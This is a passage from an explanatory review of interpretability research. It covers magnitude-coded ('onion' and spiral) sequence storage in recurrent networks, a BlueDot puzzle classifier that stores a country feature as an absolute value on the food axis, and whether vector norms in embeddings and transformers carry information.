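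Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion to a shortage of dimensions. Storing each token at each position along its own direction would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions (they give the figure as 300), and a network with 64 entries has room for only 64 perpendicular ones. An onion needs only 30 directions, one for each token.

The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the N = 64 network trained without feedback repeated its sequences perfectly, and a linear probe read 89% of them. The directions don't all have to be perpendicular. In principle, two dimensions per position would be enough if the 30 tokens were spaced 12° apart around a circle, though small errors would then turn one token into its neighbour. Feedback seems to make an onion usable, because the network can then remove each layer before reading the next. The shortage may then make the onion the easier solution to learn.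 At N = 48, the networks with feedback still repeated 95% of sequences, while those without it performed poorly.

An onion also restricts how a network can use its memory. To read the seventh token, the network has to identify and remove the first six, and a mistake at any step causes errors in the later ones. Reading in order is no handicap when the task is to repeat a sequence, but it would be if the task required reading an arbitrary position. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is unclear whether onions would be useful in networks trained on more complex tasks.

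Numerical precision is another limit. In the toy memory, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.00066. The 16-bit number format bf16 cannot represent any value between 1 and about 1.008, so adding 0.00066 to an entry of 1 changes nothing. The researchers found that networks still learned onions easily in bf16, perhaps because many entries carry copies of the same information and some are small enough for the faint layers to change them. They did not determine how many items an onion can hold.

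### Scale combined with rotation

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They studied an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, which other researchers had trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of phonemes. They joined the LSTM's two state vectors, each with 128 entries, into one vector z, and treated the change in z when the network reads a phoneme, zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁, as that phoneme's contribution.

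The contributions shrank from the first position onwards, as in an onion. In three untrained networks of the same design, their size stayed roughly constant, so the trained network had learned the decay. But contributions from the same phoneme pointed in similar directions only at neighbouring positions, and were close to perpendicular at distant ones. In a strict onion, their cosine similarity would be near 1 at any distance.

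Neighbouring phonemes could have caused this change of direction, so Momeni and colleagues turned to interventions that know only the position and the two phonemes involved. They compared the scale formula of Csordás and colleagues with a "spiral", in which the scale decays towards a floor and the phoneme's vector also rotates by an angle proportional to its position. They also tried swapping subspaces with DAS. The scores are the share of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence:

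| Result of the edit | One subspace per position | Onion formula | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 0.000 | 0.631 | 0.723 |
| Real word | 0.102 | 0.901 | 0.927 |

The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth position onwards, where decay alone leaves the scales too close to tell apart. The spiral has fewer learned parameters than the onion formula, so extra flexibility does not explain the gain. Adding rotation to the plain decay raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the onion formula lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. Momeni and colleagues suggest that the onion formula, which has a linear term as well as a decaying one, already lets the direction drift. A purely linear schedule did about as well as the onion formula, so the exponential shape seems to matter little in this network.

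The difference disappeared when both the original and the result were real words, with the onion formula reaching 99.4% accuracy and the spiral 99.6%. Edits also succeeded more often when the result sounded like English. Excluding made-up words with three-phoneme strings that no training word contains raised the spiral's accuracy on made-up words from 72% to 87%. Some edits therefore failed because the target was unfamiliar, not because the account of storage was wrong. The repeat task could not have revealed this because its tokens were random.

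If rotation gives distant positions nearly perpendicular directions, a linear probe could distinguish them even though neighbouring positions overlap. Momeni and colleagues used interventions and did not test this. They studied one trained network and expect that networks of other sizes may behave differently.

They looked for the same pattern in recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next was smaller later in a word, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between the size of the change and position. This fits both the onion and the spiral, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the size of the change to keep track of order. The data were too sparse to test for rotation.

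### Other recurrent networks and transformers

Spirals also arise in simpler networks. *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to reproduce each input after a delay of k steps. In a network with linear recurrence, the state is hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + wxₜ, so an input that arrived s steps ago contributes its value times Wˢw. When the state is two-dimensional, the best W shrinks and rotates it at every step. For instance, if W scales the state by 0.8 and rotates it by 60°, an input's contribution points the opposite way after three steps and is about half its original size.

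These networks give the newest input the largest magnitude, whereas the GRU onion gives it to the oldest. Shrinking also has a different purpose here: to clear away inputs that are no longer needed. Sharma and colleagues also assume that features lie along directions, so their work does not test onion storage.

Their results do show that a network short of space may store less. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises them: networks with a two-dimensional state kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with two steps and one with three or more. Stacking those features at different scales would have been difficult in any case, because their values vary continuously and removing a layer exactly requires knowing its size. Onions depend on a fixed list of tokens that always enter at a known scale.

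Networks can also keep items apart without using scale. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) examined networks that had to compare each object with one seen several steps earlier, and found that they held objects in separate subspaces according to how long ago each was seen. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) built this separation in by hand, giving every time step its own block of the hidden state. This network solved copying tasks with lags of 100 and 250 steps, on which an ordinary recurrent network failed, but its state has to grow with the number of steps. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found a more complicated arrangement, in which networks remembering a sequence of inputs held them on a doughnut-like surface that changed shape during recall.

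No published study appears to have tested for onions in a transformer or in a state-space model such as Mamba. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists the GRU as the only example of onion storage. State-space models are the more obvious place to look because, like the GRU, they compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. A transformer keeps separate activations for earlier tokens and can look them up through attention, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions could arise in both, arguing that large language models may be under similar pressure to compress because they have so many features relative to the size of their residual stream. A transformer that did store an onion would still need some way to peel it, either over successive network layers or by feeding its outputs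 back as it generates text.

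## What did three analyses of one magnitude-coded feature find?

Three analyses of one small text classifier found that a linear probe could not detect whether a text mentioned a country, although the classifier nearly always could. The axis analysis traced the feature to the absolute value of a projection, the plane analysis to the distance from the centre of a plane, and the XOR analysis to an interaction with another feature. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) The three accounts describe nearly the same arrangement.

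### The puzzle

The classifier comes from BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a public competition held in 2026 by an organisation that runs courses on AI safety. A pre-trained encoder called MiniLM turns each short text into 384 numbers. A five-layer network on top of it estimates the probability of eight features: whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part, whether it is a question, and its sentiment. A text can have several features. For example, "Is pizza better in Italy?" is a question that mentions a food and a country. The network predicts each feature correctly more than 95% of the time.

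BlueDot told entrants that, after a particular layer, seven of the features each had their own direction and one did not. Entrants had to identify the exception, which is country, and explain its geometry. The layer is the second hidden layer, after its ReLU, where each activation has 64 entries.

The three analyses are forum posts by entrants, not peer-reviewed papers. BlueDot lists more than a hundred correct submissions but does not explain on the puzzle page how it trained the network. All three entrants studied the same trained network, so their agreement is evidence about that network, not about how common the arrangement is.

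### What the simplest tests found

The axis analysis fitted two probes to each feature, a logistic regression and a small non-linear network. For country, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.487 and the network had an AUC of 0.987. For each of the other seven features, both probes had AUCs of at least 0.995.

The plane and XOR analyses reported accuracy instead, and their linear probes classified country correctly only 44.5% and 43% of the time. With this geometry, a badly placed threshold can push accuracy below 50%, which is a simpler explanation than the probe having learned the feature backwards. Suppose there are points at −3, −1, 1 and 3, with the feature on at the inner two. A rule that answers "on" below a threshold is right for 75% of the points if the threshold is 2, 50% if it is 0 and 25% if it is −2. Log loss pushes the probe's weights towards zero here, so small chance variations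 in the sample can decide where the threshold falls. AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

The axis analysis next assigned each text to the class with the nearer mean, which was right 49.5% of the time. Its author concluded that the texts with a country have no common centre. That doesn't follow, because choosing the nearer mean is itself a linear rule. An activation x is closer to the "on" mean μ₁ than to the "off" mean μ₀ when this difference is positive:

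‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·x + ‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²

The squared terms in x cancel, leaving a linear score. The rule fails whenever the two means coincide, even if one class clusters tightly around the shared mean and the other surrounds it.

The norm of the whole activation did better. Activations for texts with a country were shorter on average, and ranking texts by shortness gave an AUC of 0.79, well above chance but far below the non-linear probe. This is probably because the squared norm adds up the squares of all 64 entries, and the other seven features change many of them. A researcher who stopped here would have wrongly concluded that the feature was stored in the norm of the whole activation.

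### The size of one projection

To find the right quantity, the axis analysis fitted a quadratic probe, which can use squares and products of coordinates, to the eight directions along which activations varied most. The probe's AUC was 0.973. Its quadratic terms can be rewritten as a weighted sum of squared positions along eight perpendicular axes. The two strongest weights were −8.47 and −2.58, and the other six lay between −0.93 and 0.70. A negative weight means that moving away from zero in either direction along that axis lowers the probe's score for a country. The strongest axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

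That axis was close to one that the network already used for something else. Its cosine similarity with the linear probe for food was 0.87, while no other feature's probe exceeded 0.39 in either direction. Squaring the projection onto the food probe's own direction gave an AUC of 0.976 for country. Food therefore depends on the sign of this projection and country on its size, as in this simplified version:

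| The text mentions | Projection onto the food axis | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Food but no country | 3 | 3 |
| Food and a country | 1 | 1 |
| A country but no food | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 3 |

A threshold at 0 on the projection detects food without error, and a threshold at 2 on the distance detects country without error. No linear probe can detect country, because texts with and without a country both have an average projection of zero.

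The labels do not explain the sharing. Among 1,500 texts, the four combinations of food and country each occurred between 365 and 386 times, so knowing whether a text mentions food barely helps predict whether it mentions a country. The axis analysis also compared country with the AND, OR and XOR of every pair of the other seven features. The best of these 63 combinations matched country for 51.2% of texts, about as often as a coin toss would.

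The even split also affects whether a linear probe can find country. If only one text in ten mentions food in the simplified version, the average projection becomes −0.8 for texts with a country and −2.4 for texts without. Using the projection itself as a linear score for country then gives an AUC of 0.9, and a threshold at −2 is right 95% of the time, even though the network has not changed. A researcher who tested the same encoding on ordinary text, where food is rarer, might have found country with a linear probe and never suspected that the network had stored it in an absolute value.

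### Distance in a plane

The plane analysis used small non-linear probes that first compressed the 64 entries into a few learned coordinates. One coordinate gave 94.7% accuracy on country. Two gave 97.3%, about the same as the 96.7% from a probe with all 64 entries. In a plot of the two coordinates, the texts with a country formed four groups near the centre, and the texts without one formed groups farther out.

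Using just the direction from the centre gave accuracies of 98.3% for food and 98.0% for sentiment, but only 46.3% for country. The four groups correspond to the four combinations of food and sentiment, and a country in the text moves it towards the centre within its group's part of the plane.

This picture is compatible with the single axis. Seen edge-on, a plane becomes a line, and a region at its centre becomes the middle of that line. In the puzzle, texts with and without food lie on opposite sides of the centre, so few of the outer texts project close to zero on the food axis. If the texts were instead spread evenly around two circles with radii 1 and 2, a third of the outer circle would project into the same range as the inner one, and a threshold on the absolute value would be right at most 83% of the time.

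The quadratic probe's second weight, −2.58, is also evidence of a second dimension. If only the two strongest axes counted, the boundary between "country" and "no country" would be an ellipse about 1.8 times as long as it is wide, and narrowest along the food axis. The plane analysis also found an elliptical boundary, but more directly. It placed activations at many positions in the plane, kept the other 62 dimensions fixed, and recorded the classifier's output, which was "country" inside an ellipse around the centre and "no country" outside it.

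### Does the classifier use the distance?

The plane analysis then intervened by editing each text's activation. For texts without a country, moving the activation towards the centre, while keeping its direction and the other 62 dimensions unchanged, flipped the country prediction 82.1% of the time. For texts with a country, moving the activation outwards flipped the prediction 99.2% of the time. Predictions for the other seven features changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases.

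The post does not explain why inward moves failed more often, but the shape of the boundary may be the reason. A text moved outwards only has to leave the ellipse, but one moved inwards has to end up inside it, and a distance that is short enough along the ellipse's length may be too long across its width.

A probe can find a plane that contains the information even if the network uses a somewhat different one. To check for this, the author computed the gradient of the classifier's country output at each text, which is the direction of activation change that alters the output fastest. This method needs neither labels nor a probe. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients. The plane they defined was close but not identical to the probe's plane, with an overlap of 0.757 on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. Across training runs, the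 best probes had overlaps of 0.68 to 0.76 and the weaker ones about 0.33, so probes that read country better also tended to find planes closer to the classifier's own.

The author also moved every text to the same average position in the probe's plane and changed nothing else. The classifier's accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, and its accuracy on every other feature fell by at most two percentage points.

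The post concludes from this that no usable copy of country remained outside the plane. That is right for the classifier as BlueDot trained it, which evidently used no other source. But a new probe might learn to read country from information outside the plane that this classifier ignores. The average position is probably near the centre, where the classifier outputs "country" for any text, which is correct for half of a balanced dataset.

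The result for food is more surprising. The classifier hardly needed the plane for food or sentiment, even though both are easy to read from it. It must have been able to get them from other dimensions as well. So country shares an axis with food, but the network also represents food elsewhere.

### Why an absolute value can look like an XOR

The XOR analysis described country as a "pure XOR with food". This describes how the network encodes country in the activation. It would be wrong as a description of the labels, since the country and food labels are almost independent. In the simplified version, mentioning a country lowers the projection from 3 to 1 if the text also mentions food, but raises it from −3 to −1 if the text does not. Over a balanced set of texts, these changes cancel out.

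A little algebra shows that this is the same code. Let f be 1 for a text that mentions food and −1 for one that does not, and let c do the same for country. The four projections in the table are then

p = 2f − fc

The product fc is 1 when the two labels agree and −1 when they differ, which is an XOR written with signs. Multiplying by f undoes it, because f² is always 1:

pf = 2 − c

The right-hand side depends on country alone, so one threshold can read it. And since the sign of p always matches food in this version, multiplying by f is the same as multiplying by sign(p), which gives the absolute value:

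pf = p·sign(p) = |p|

The XOR analysis applied this multiplication to the real activations. Among texts that mention food, it took the direction that separates those that mention a country from those that don't. It then projected every activation onto that direction and multiplied the result by the food sign. A linear probe's accuracy on country rose from 43% to 93%. The method needs no outside information about food because food is easy to read linearly at that layer.

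Not every XOR is a distance in disguise, however. A teaching page for particle physicists, HSF Training's *Feature selection and “the kernel trick”*, gives the textbook versions of both problems. A linear classifier can solve a circle if it receives the squares of the two coordinates, and can solve an XOR if it receives only their product. The product is a difference of two squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

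If the network had used separate, perpendicular axes for food and for the product fc, a quadratic probe would have found two strong axes with weights of opposite sign. The axis analysis found one dominant negative weight, and the only positive weight was less than a tenth as large. This favours describing the geometry as an absolute value, with the XOR explaining how food and country combine to produce it.

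### How the linear copy disappears and returns

Country was easy to read linearly just before this layer and again just after it. Combining the results of the XOR and plane analyses gives the following accuracies for linear probes:

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy on country |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0.99 |
| Second layer before its ReLU, 53 entries | 0.981 |
| Second layer before its ReLU, other 11 entries | 0.476 |
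| Second layer after its ReLU | 0.43 |
| Third hidden layer | 0.96 |

The 53 entries are negative for nearly every text. Suppose one of them is −1 when a text mentions a country and −3 when it does not. A linear probe with a threshold at −2 separates the two cases perfectly, but the ReLU turns both values into 0. The other 11 entries pass through the ReLU, and they encode country only as a distance.

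Distance from the centre of the plane also worked for classifying texts before the ReLU, with 93.1% accuracy compared with 94.8% after it. The step from the first hidden layer to the values before the ReLU is linear, so it can rotate, stretch or discard parts of its input but cannot compute a new square or absolute value. The first hidden layer must therefore already contain country in both forms, and the ReLU removes only one of them.

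The linear copy in the 53 entries was almost useless to the classifier because later layers receive zeros from those entries. A researcher who probed the second layer before its ReLU would have found country with 98% accuracy and could easily have concluded that the network relies on a linear code there. Probing the same layer before and after the ReLU supports opposite conclusions, so researchers need to specify which activations they probed.

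The third layer turns the distance back into something linear. Each of its units multiplies the activation by a set of weights, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, so it stays at zero on one side of a boundary and grows with distance on the other. Two such units are enough for the simplified version:

ReLU(p − 1) + ReLU(−p − 1)

At projections of 3, 1, −1 and −3, the two units' outputs add up to 2, 0, 0 and 2. A linear probe on both units can therefore separate ±3 from ±1 by adding the outputs and putting a threshold at 1.

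A plane needs more units, facing in more directions. HSF Training notes that a network given only the raw coordinates needs at least three hidden units to separate a circle from its surroundings. Three boundaries can enclose a triangle, and adding more brings the shape closer to a circle. In the plane analysis, the 16 third-layer units that mattered most for country all worked in roughly this way, each with its boundary facing outwards from the centre. They were not evenly spaced, which helps explain why the classifier's boundary is an ellipse.

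The probe error rises to chance at the second layer and drops again at the third, unlike the error of Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50. If no connection bypasses the second layer, this pattern shows that the probe there missed information about country, because the third layer could not contain that information if the second had lost it. A researcher with linear probes at every layer can therefore draw this conclusion before training any non-linear probes.

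### Would ordinary training produce this code?

The axis analysis attributed the shared axis to a shortage of space, on the grounds that a network with too few free directions will start to use one for two features. This explanation does not fit the layer well, since it has 64 entries for eight features, and even the 11 that remain after the ReLU are enough to give each feature its own perpendicular direction. The smallest GRUs, by contrast, did have too few dimensions.

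The plane analysis suggests instead that BlueDot may have deliberately trained the network to defeat linear probes at this one layer. The 11 surviving entries give this some support. Country is almost perfectly readable in the previous layer, and most linear combinations of that layer's entries should carry some trace of it, but a linear probe can recover none from these 11 entries together.

Another entrant trained a similar five-layer classifier on MiniLM embeddings to predict the eight labels, with no penalty for leaving country linearly readable. Although the design forced three entries of the second layer to lie within a chosen shape, a linear probe recovered country from that layer with an AUC of 0.9996. One more network is weak evidence, but it also suggests that the task alone does not lead to a distance code.

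For their entries, several participants trained networks that can use a feature that is hard for a linear probe to read. The puzzle therefore shows that a working classifier can depend on a magnitude-coded feature, but it leaves open whether networks ever store a feature this way without being trained to.

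## Does the length of a language model's vectors carry information the model uses?

The length, or norm, of a language model's vectors affects its output, but there is little evidence that models store features in it. The norms of word and sentence embeddings correlate with some properties of a text, partly because of how researchers average the embeddings and partly because of the training objective. Inside a transformer, normalisation layers remove an activation's norm before each block reads it. The norm still determines how much later blocks can change the activation's direction, so altering it can harm the model's performance even if it encodes nothing about the input.

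### The norms of sentence embeddings

An embedding is a vector that represents a word or a sentence. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested whether a probe could learn anything from the norms of embeddings alone. They spoiled one part of each embedding at a time and retrained the probe:

- *Random direction.* They replaced the embedding with random numbers and rescaled these to the original norm. For example, (3, 4) has norm 5, so a random draw of (−1, 1) becomes (−3.54, 3.54).
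- *Random norm.* They kept the direction and drew a new norm. If the draw is 8, (3, 4) becomes (4.8, 6.4).
- *Both.* This leaves pure noise, which shows how well a probe scores with no information at all.

If a probe outperforms a pure-noise baseline when the vectors' directions are random, it must be using the norm. Klubička and Kelleher trained each probe 50 times and compared 99% confidence intervals to detect very small differences.

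They took embeddings from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, and from BERT, a transformer whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. They averaged the word vectors of each sentence and used a small non-linear network as the probe. Of ten tasks, these are the ones where they concluded that the norm carried information, with the probe's AUC:

| Task | Intact | Random norm | Random direction |
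|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe: sentence length | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 |
| GloVe: top-level phrase structure | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.533 |
| GloVe: depth of the parse tree | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.514 |
| GloVe: which of 1,000 words appears | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.504 |
| BERT: two neighbouring words swapped | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 |
| BERT: one word replaced | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 |
| BERT: top-level phrase structure | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 |

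They found no information about tense, the order of two clauses, or whether the subject or object was singular in either model's norm. Even for the tasks in the table, replacing the norm with a random one barely lowered the score, so the probe could do almost as well using only the direction.

The last column probably understates how much information the norm carries. In BERT, the norm had a correlation of −0.32 with whether two words had been swapped. If the norms in the two classes followed normal curves of equal width, ranking sentences by norm would give an AUC of about 0.69. The probe reached only 0.556, perhaps because the norm had to be recovered from 768 random entries.

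Averaging explains at least part of the GloVe result. If n unrelated vectors each have norm 6, their average has a norm of about 6/√n, which is 3 for four words and 1 for 36. Longer sentences therefore get shorter vectors, even if no word vector contains information about sentence length. Klubička and Kelleher credit this explanation to Adi and colleagues, and add that it doesn't apply to BERT, whose vector entries are not centred on zero.

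Averaging could still matter for BERT in another way, because the norm of an average depends on how closely the word vectors agree in direction. For example, two word vectors of norm 1 have an average with norm 0.87 if they are 60° apart and 0.71 if they are 90° apart. A word that doesn't fit its sentence could lower this agreement, which would match the finding that disrupted sentences had shorter vectors. The information would then be in the angles between word vectors, and averaging would turn it into a length.

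If BERT's norm does reflect words that are out of place, it should also help to identify idioms, because "spill the beans" is an odd combination of words when the context doesn't involve beans. Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) tested this in *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* with 1,205 sentences that used an expression either idiomatically or literally. Their probe had to classify expressions that it had not seen in training. It reached an AUC of 0.841 with intact BERT embeddings, but only 0.499, which is chance level, when the embeddings kept their norms and had random directions. The norm alone therefore didn't help the probe. However, they left open whether the norm carries information about idioms, because other parts of their evidence conflicted and the dataset had flaws.

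### Word norms and information gain

Word embeddings provide a better-understood case. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, showed that a word's squared norm tracks how much the word reveals about its neighbours. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

Here p(w′) is how common the word w′ is overall, p(w′|w) is how common it is near w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Seeing "the" barely helps predict which words are nearby, and its KL divergence in the corpus was 0.04. For "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, it was 10.31.

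Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional embeddings on 17 million words with skip-gram, a method that learns vectors by predicting nearby words. Among words that appeared more than 1,000 times, a linear fit on KL(w) explained 83% of the variation in squared norm. They excluded rarer words from this fit because the counts for those words are too unreliable, and in later tests they corrected both KL(w) and squared norm for word frequency.

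The relationship follows from the way skip-gram makes predictions:

1. The model gives each word a vector u and each possible neighbour a vector v. The predicted probability of a neighbour is proportional to a fixed base rate times exp(u·v).
2. Some vector u₀ reproduces the overall word frequencies. A word with u = u₀ reveals nothing about its neighbours.
3. For vectors near u₀, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance: 2KL(w) ≈ (u − u₀)ᵀG(u − u₀), where G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors.
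4. The average word vector is close to u₀. If we subtract it from u and multiply the result by the square root of G, the squared norm is therefore about 2KL(w).

The theory fits real embeddings only approximately. It predicts a slope of 1 for the relationship in the last step, but Oyama and colleagues found a slope of 1.38. The slope was 0.91 when they estimated u₀ from the vectors for "the", "of" and "and".

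A one-dimensional example shows why this quantity is magnitude-coded. Suppose there are two possible neighbours, equally common overall, with v = 1 and v = −1:

| u | Probabilities of the two neighbours | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62%, 38% | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 73%, 27% | 0.111 |
| −0.5 | 27%, 73% | 0.111 |

Doubling u makes the KL divergence almost four times as large, but reversing the sign of u leaves the divergence unchanged. The sign of u indicates which neighbour is more likely, and its absolute value indicates how informative the word is. If positive and negative values of u are equally common, a linear probe on u can read the sign but not the absolute value.

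In skip-gram models, a vector's norm tracks information gain because longer vectors produce more extreme predictions, not because training rewards recording information gain. Oyama and colleagues extend the theory to language models, whose last layer turns an activation into word probabilities with the same kind of formula. The centred and rescaled norm of that activation should therefore track how far the prediction departs from overall word frequencies. In most current models, though, a normalisation layer fixes the activation's scale just before it reaches the last layer.

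### What normalisation removes and what it leaves

Each block of a transformer reads a token's activation in the residual stream, computes an update Δ and adds it. Most current models normalise the block's input first. The simpler kind of normalisation layer, RMSNorm, divides the activation h by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √(mean of the squared entries)

The learned vector g rescales each entry separately. If every entry of g is 1, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying h by any positive α leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A block whose input passes through RMSNorm therefore receives the direction of h but not its length.

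LayerNorm, which is older than RMSNorm, subtracts the average entry before rescaling. It turns (1, 2, 6), (2, 4, 12) and (11, 12, 16) all into about (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). So LayerNorm discards the vector's overall scale, as RMSNorm does, and also any amount added equally to all entries.

BERT applies LayerNorm at the end of each layer, so the word vectors that Klubička and Kelleher averaged had just been normalized. Their lengths could differ only through LayerNorm's learned gains and offsets. This makes it more likely that the norm of a sentence vector mainly reflected how closely its word vectors aligned.

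In models that normalise only the input to each block, the residual stream itself keeps its length. This length decides how far an update turns the activation. Suppose a block reads the direction (1, 0) and adds Δ = (0, 2):

| Activation before | Activation after | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 45° |
| (10, 0) | (10, 2) | 11.3° |
| (40, 0) | (40, 2) | 2.9° |

The block computes the same update each time, because it sees the same normalised input. But the next block sees three different directions. The effect of rescaling an activation by α follows from a line of algebra:

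αh + Δ = α(h + Δ/α)

The next normalisation layer removes the α outside the brackets, so doubling an activation is equivalent to keeping it the same and halving the update. The same holds for all later updates, as long as the blocks compute the same updates as before. In a real model, the blocks after the first update receive slightly different inputs, so their updates change too.

A network could turn a norm into a direction by adding a fixed vector before rescaling. Suppose a feature is off at (2, 0) and on at (10, 0), and a block always adds (0, 2). After the sum is rescaled to unit length, its second coordinate is 0.71 when the feature is off and 0.20 when it is on, so a later block can read the feature linearly. The model can therefore use a feature stored in the norm, but only after a further step.

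A few very large entries can dominate the norm of a language model's activation vector. In 2024 Sun and colleagues described these "massive activations", which can be thousands of times larger than the other entries. They appear at a few fixed coordinates and on particular tokens, often the first, and their values hardly depend on the text. If a vector has one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of size 1, its norm is about 1,002. Doubling all the smaller entries raises the norm to only about 1,008. A comparison of norms can therefore mostly reflect which tokens have a massive activation, unless the researcher removes those entries or analyses those tokens separately.

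### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

To find out whether a model depends on direction or norm, a researcher can disturb one and leave the other alone. This is only a fair comparison if the disturbances are equally large. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, matched them by distance. For a chosen distance δ, they either rescaled an activation or rotated it in a random direction, so that in both cases it ended up δ away from where it started. The scale factor and the angle are

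α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖ and θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

For an activation of norm 20 and δ = 5, this means multiplying by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating by 14.4°.

Their main model was Pythia-410M, a 24-layer transformer with LayerNorm. They applied the change to every token at each of layers 8 to 15, where activations typically have norms of 15 to 25. They measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia and the accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Without the change, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5%.

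| δ | Loss increase: rotation | Loss increase: rescaling | Agreement accuracy: rotation | Agreement accuracy: rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 | 77.1% | 56.0% |
| 15 | 7.718 | 4.600 | 67.4% | 53.5% |

At the smallest distance, rotations raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescalings did. But on grammatical agreement at δ = 5, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation by only 1.6. Vardhan and Teja conclude that a vector's direction mainly governs attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, while its length adjusts how intensively the model processes grammar.

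The result for loss can be explained without assuming that direction and length have different roles. Rotating a vector changes the input to the next block, but LayerNorm removes any rescaling before the block's computation. Rescaling therefore only changes the relative weight of later updates, and a factor of 0.95 or 1.05 (δ = 1 at norm 20) changes that weight very little.

The two disturbances also don't stay equal. By the last layer, rotations with δ = 5 had moved activations 123.8 from their original positions, and rescalings had moved them 38.9. Vardhan and Teja describe this as the network amplifying errors in direction. Some of the movement comes from disturbing eight layers in a row, since eight independent changes of size 5 would add up to about 14 without any amplification. At layer 15, the distance was close to that for rescalings, at 12.7, but was 35.9 for rotations, so the network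 seems to amplify the rotations.

The agreement result is harder to explain. After rotations with δ = 5, the model's loss was about 7.9, as high as if it were guessing among some 2,600 equally likely tokens, yet it still preferred the grammatical sentence 88% of the time. After rescalings, the loss was equivalent to guessing among only about 120 tokens, but accuracy was much lower. One possible reason is that the test compares two sentences, so damage that lowers both probabilities equally doesn't change which one the model prefers. Random rotations in 1,024 dimensions probably do similar damage each time, but scaling up and scaling down may have quite different effects. If the two sentences in a pair received different random choices, rescaling could change the model's preference for reasons unrelated to grammar. Giving both sentences the same scale factors would rule this out.

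Vardhan and Teja's own explanation is that the norm encodes how deep a word lies in the sentence's grammatical tree. They found a correlation of 0.142 between norm and depth. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁵, but that reflects the thousands of tokens in the sample. A correlation of 0.142 means that depth accounts for 2% of the variance in the norm, which is too little to tell a model which noun is the subject. Word frequency or position in the sentence might also account for it. (Structural probes do recover depth from a squared length, but only after a learned linear map has picked out the relevant directions.)

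They also report that rescaling reduced this correlation by 75%, while rotation reduced it by only 11%. This adds little evidence, because randomly changing the norm would weaken its correlation with anything, and rotations by design don't change the norm.

Vardhan and Teja also found much more information about part of speech in the direction of activations than in their norm. A probe on the whole activation was 82.3% accurate, one on the direction alone 81.6%, and one on the norm alone 29.7%, where guessing would give 16.7%. In the layers they disturbed (8, 12, 16 and 20), the norm-only probe scored between 18.8% and 19.7%, so the norm contained almost no information about part of speech there. They infer that direction encodes the grammatical category while the norm controls its use, but the same pattern would appear if the norm changed the weight of later updates without encoding anything.

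A separate layer-by-layer analysis gave a larger gap, averaging 91.6% for the whole activation and 79.9% for the direction. This could mean the norm helps when a probe can combine it with direction. The gap could also come from a penalty on the probe's weights, since the entries of a 1,024-dimensional unit vector are only about 0.03 in size.

To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja ran the disturbed model again but inserted the attention outputs from an undisturbed run. This recovered 28.4% of the loss increase from rotations and 15.2% of the increase from rescalings. Inserting undisturbed LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 instead recovered 13.7% for rotations and 29.9% for rescalings. They suggest that the remaining damage passes through the feed-forward parts of the blocks and the residual stream. But when the LayerNorm outputs are restored, every part of those eight layers receives an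 undisturbed input. The roughly 70% of rescaling damage that remains must therefore travel along the residual stream into later layers, as expected from the algebra for αh + Δ.

Tests on other models weaken the proposed division further:

| Model | Normalisation | Loss increase from rotation ÷ rescaling (δ = 2) | Recovered by attention repair: rotation, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | LayerNorm | 23.2 | 28.4%, 15.2% |
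| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 56.8 | 23.8%, 2.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | LayerNorm | 32.7 | 27.0%, 34.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | 0.2 | – |

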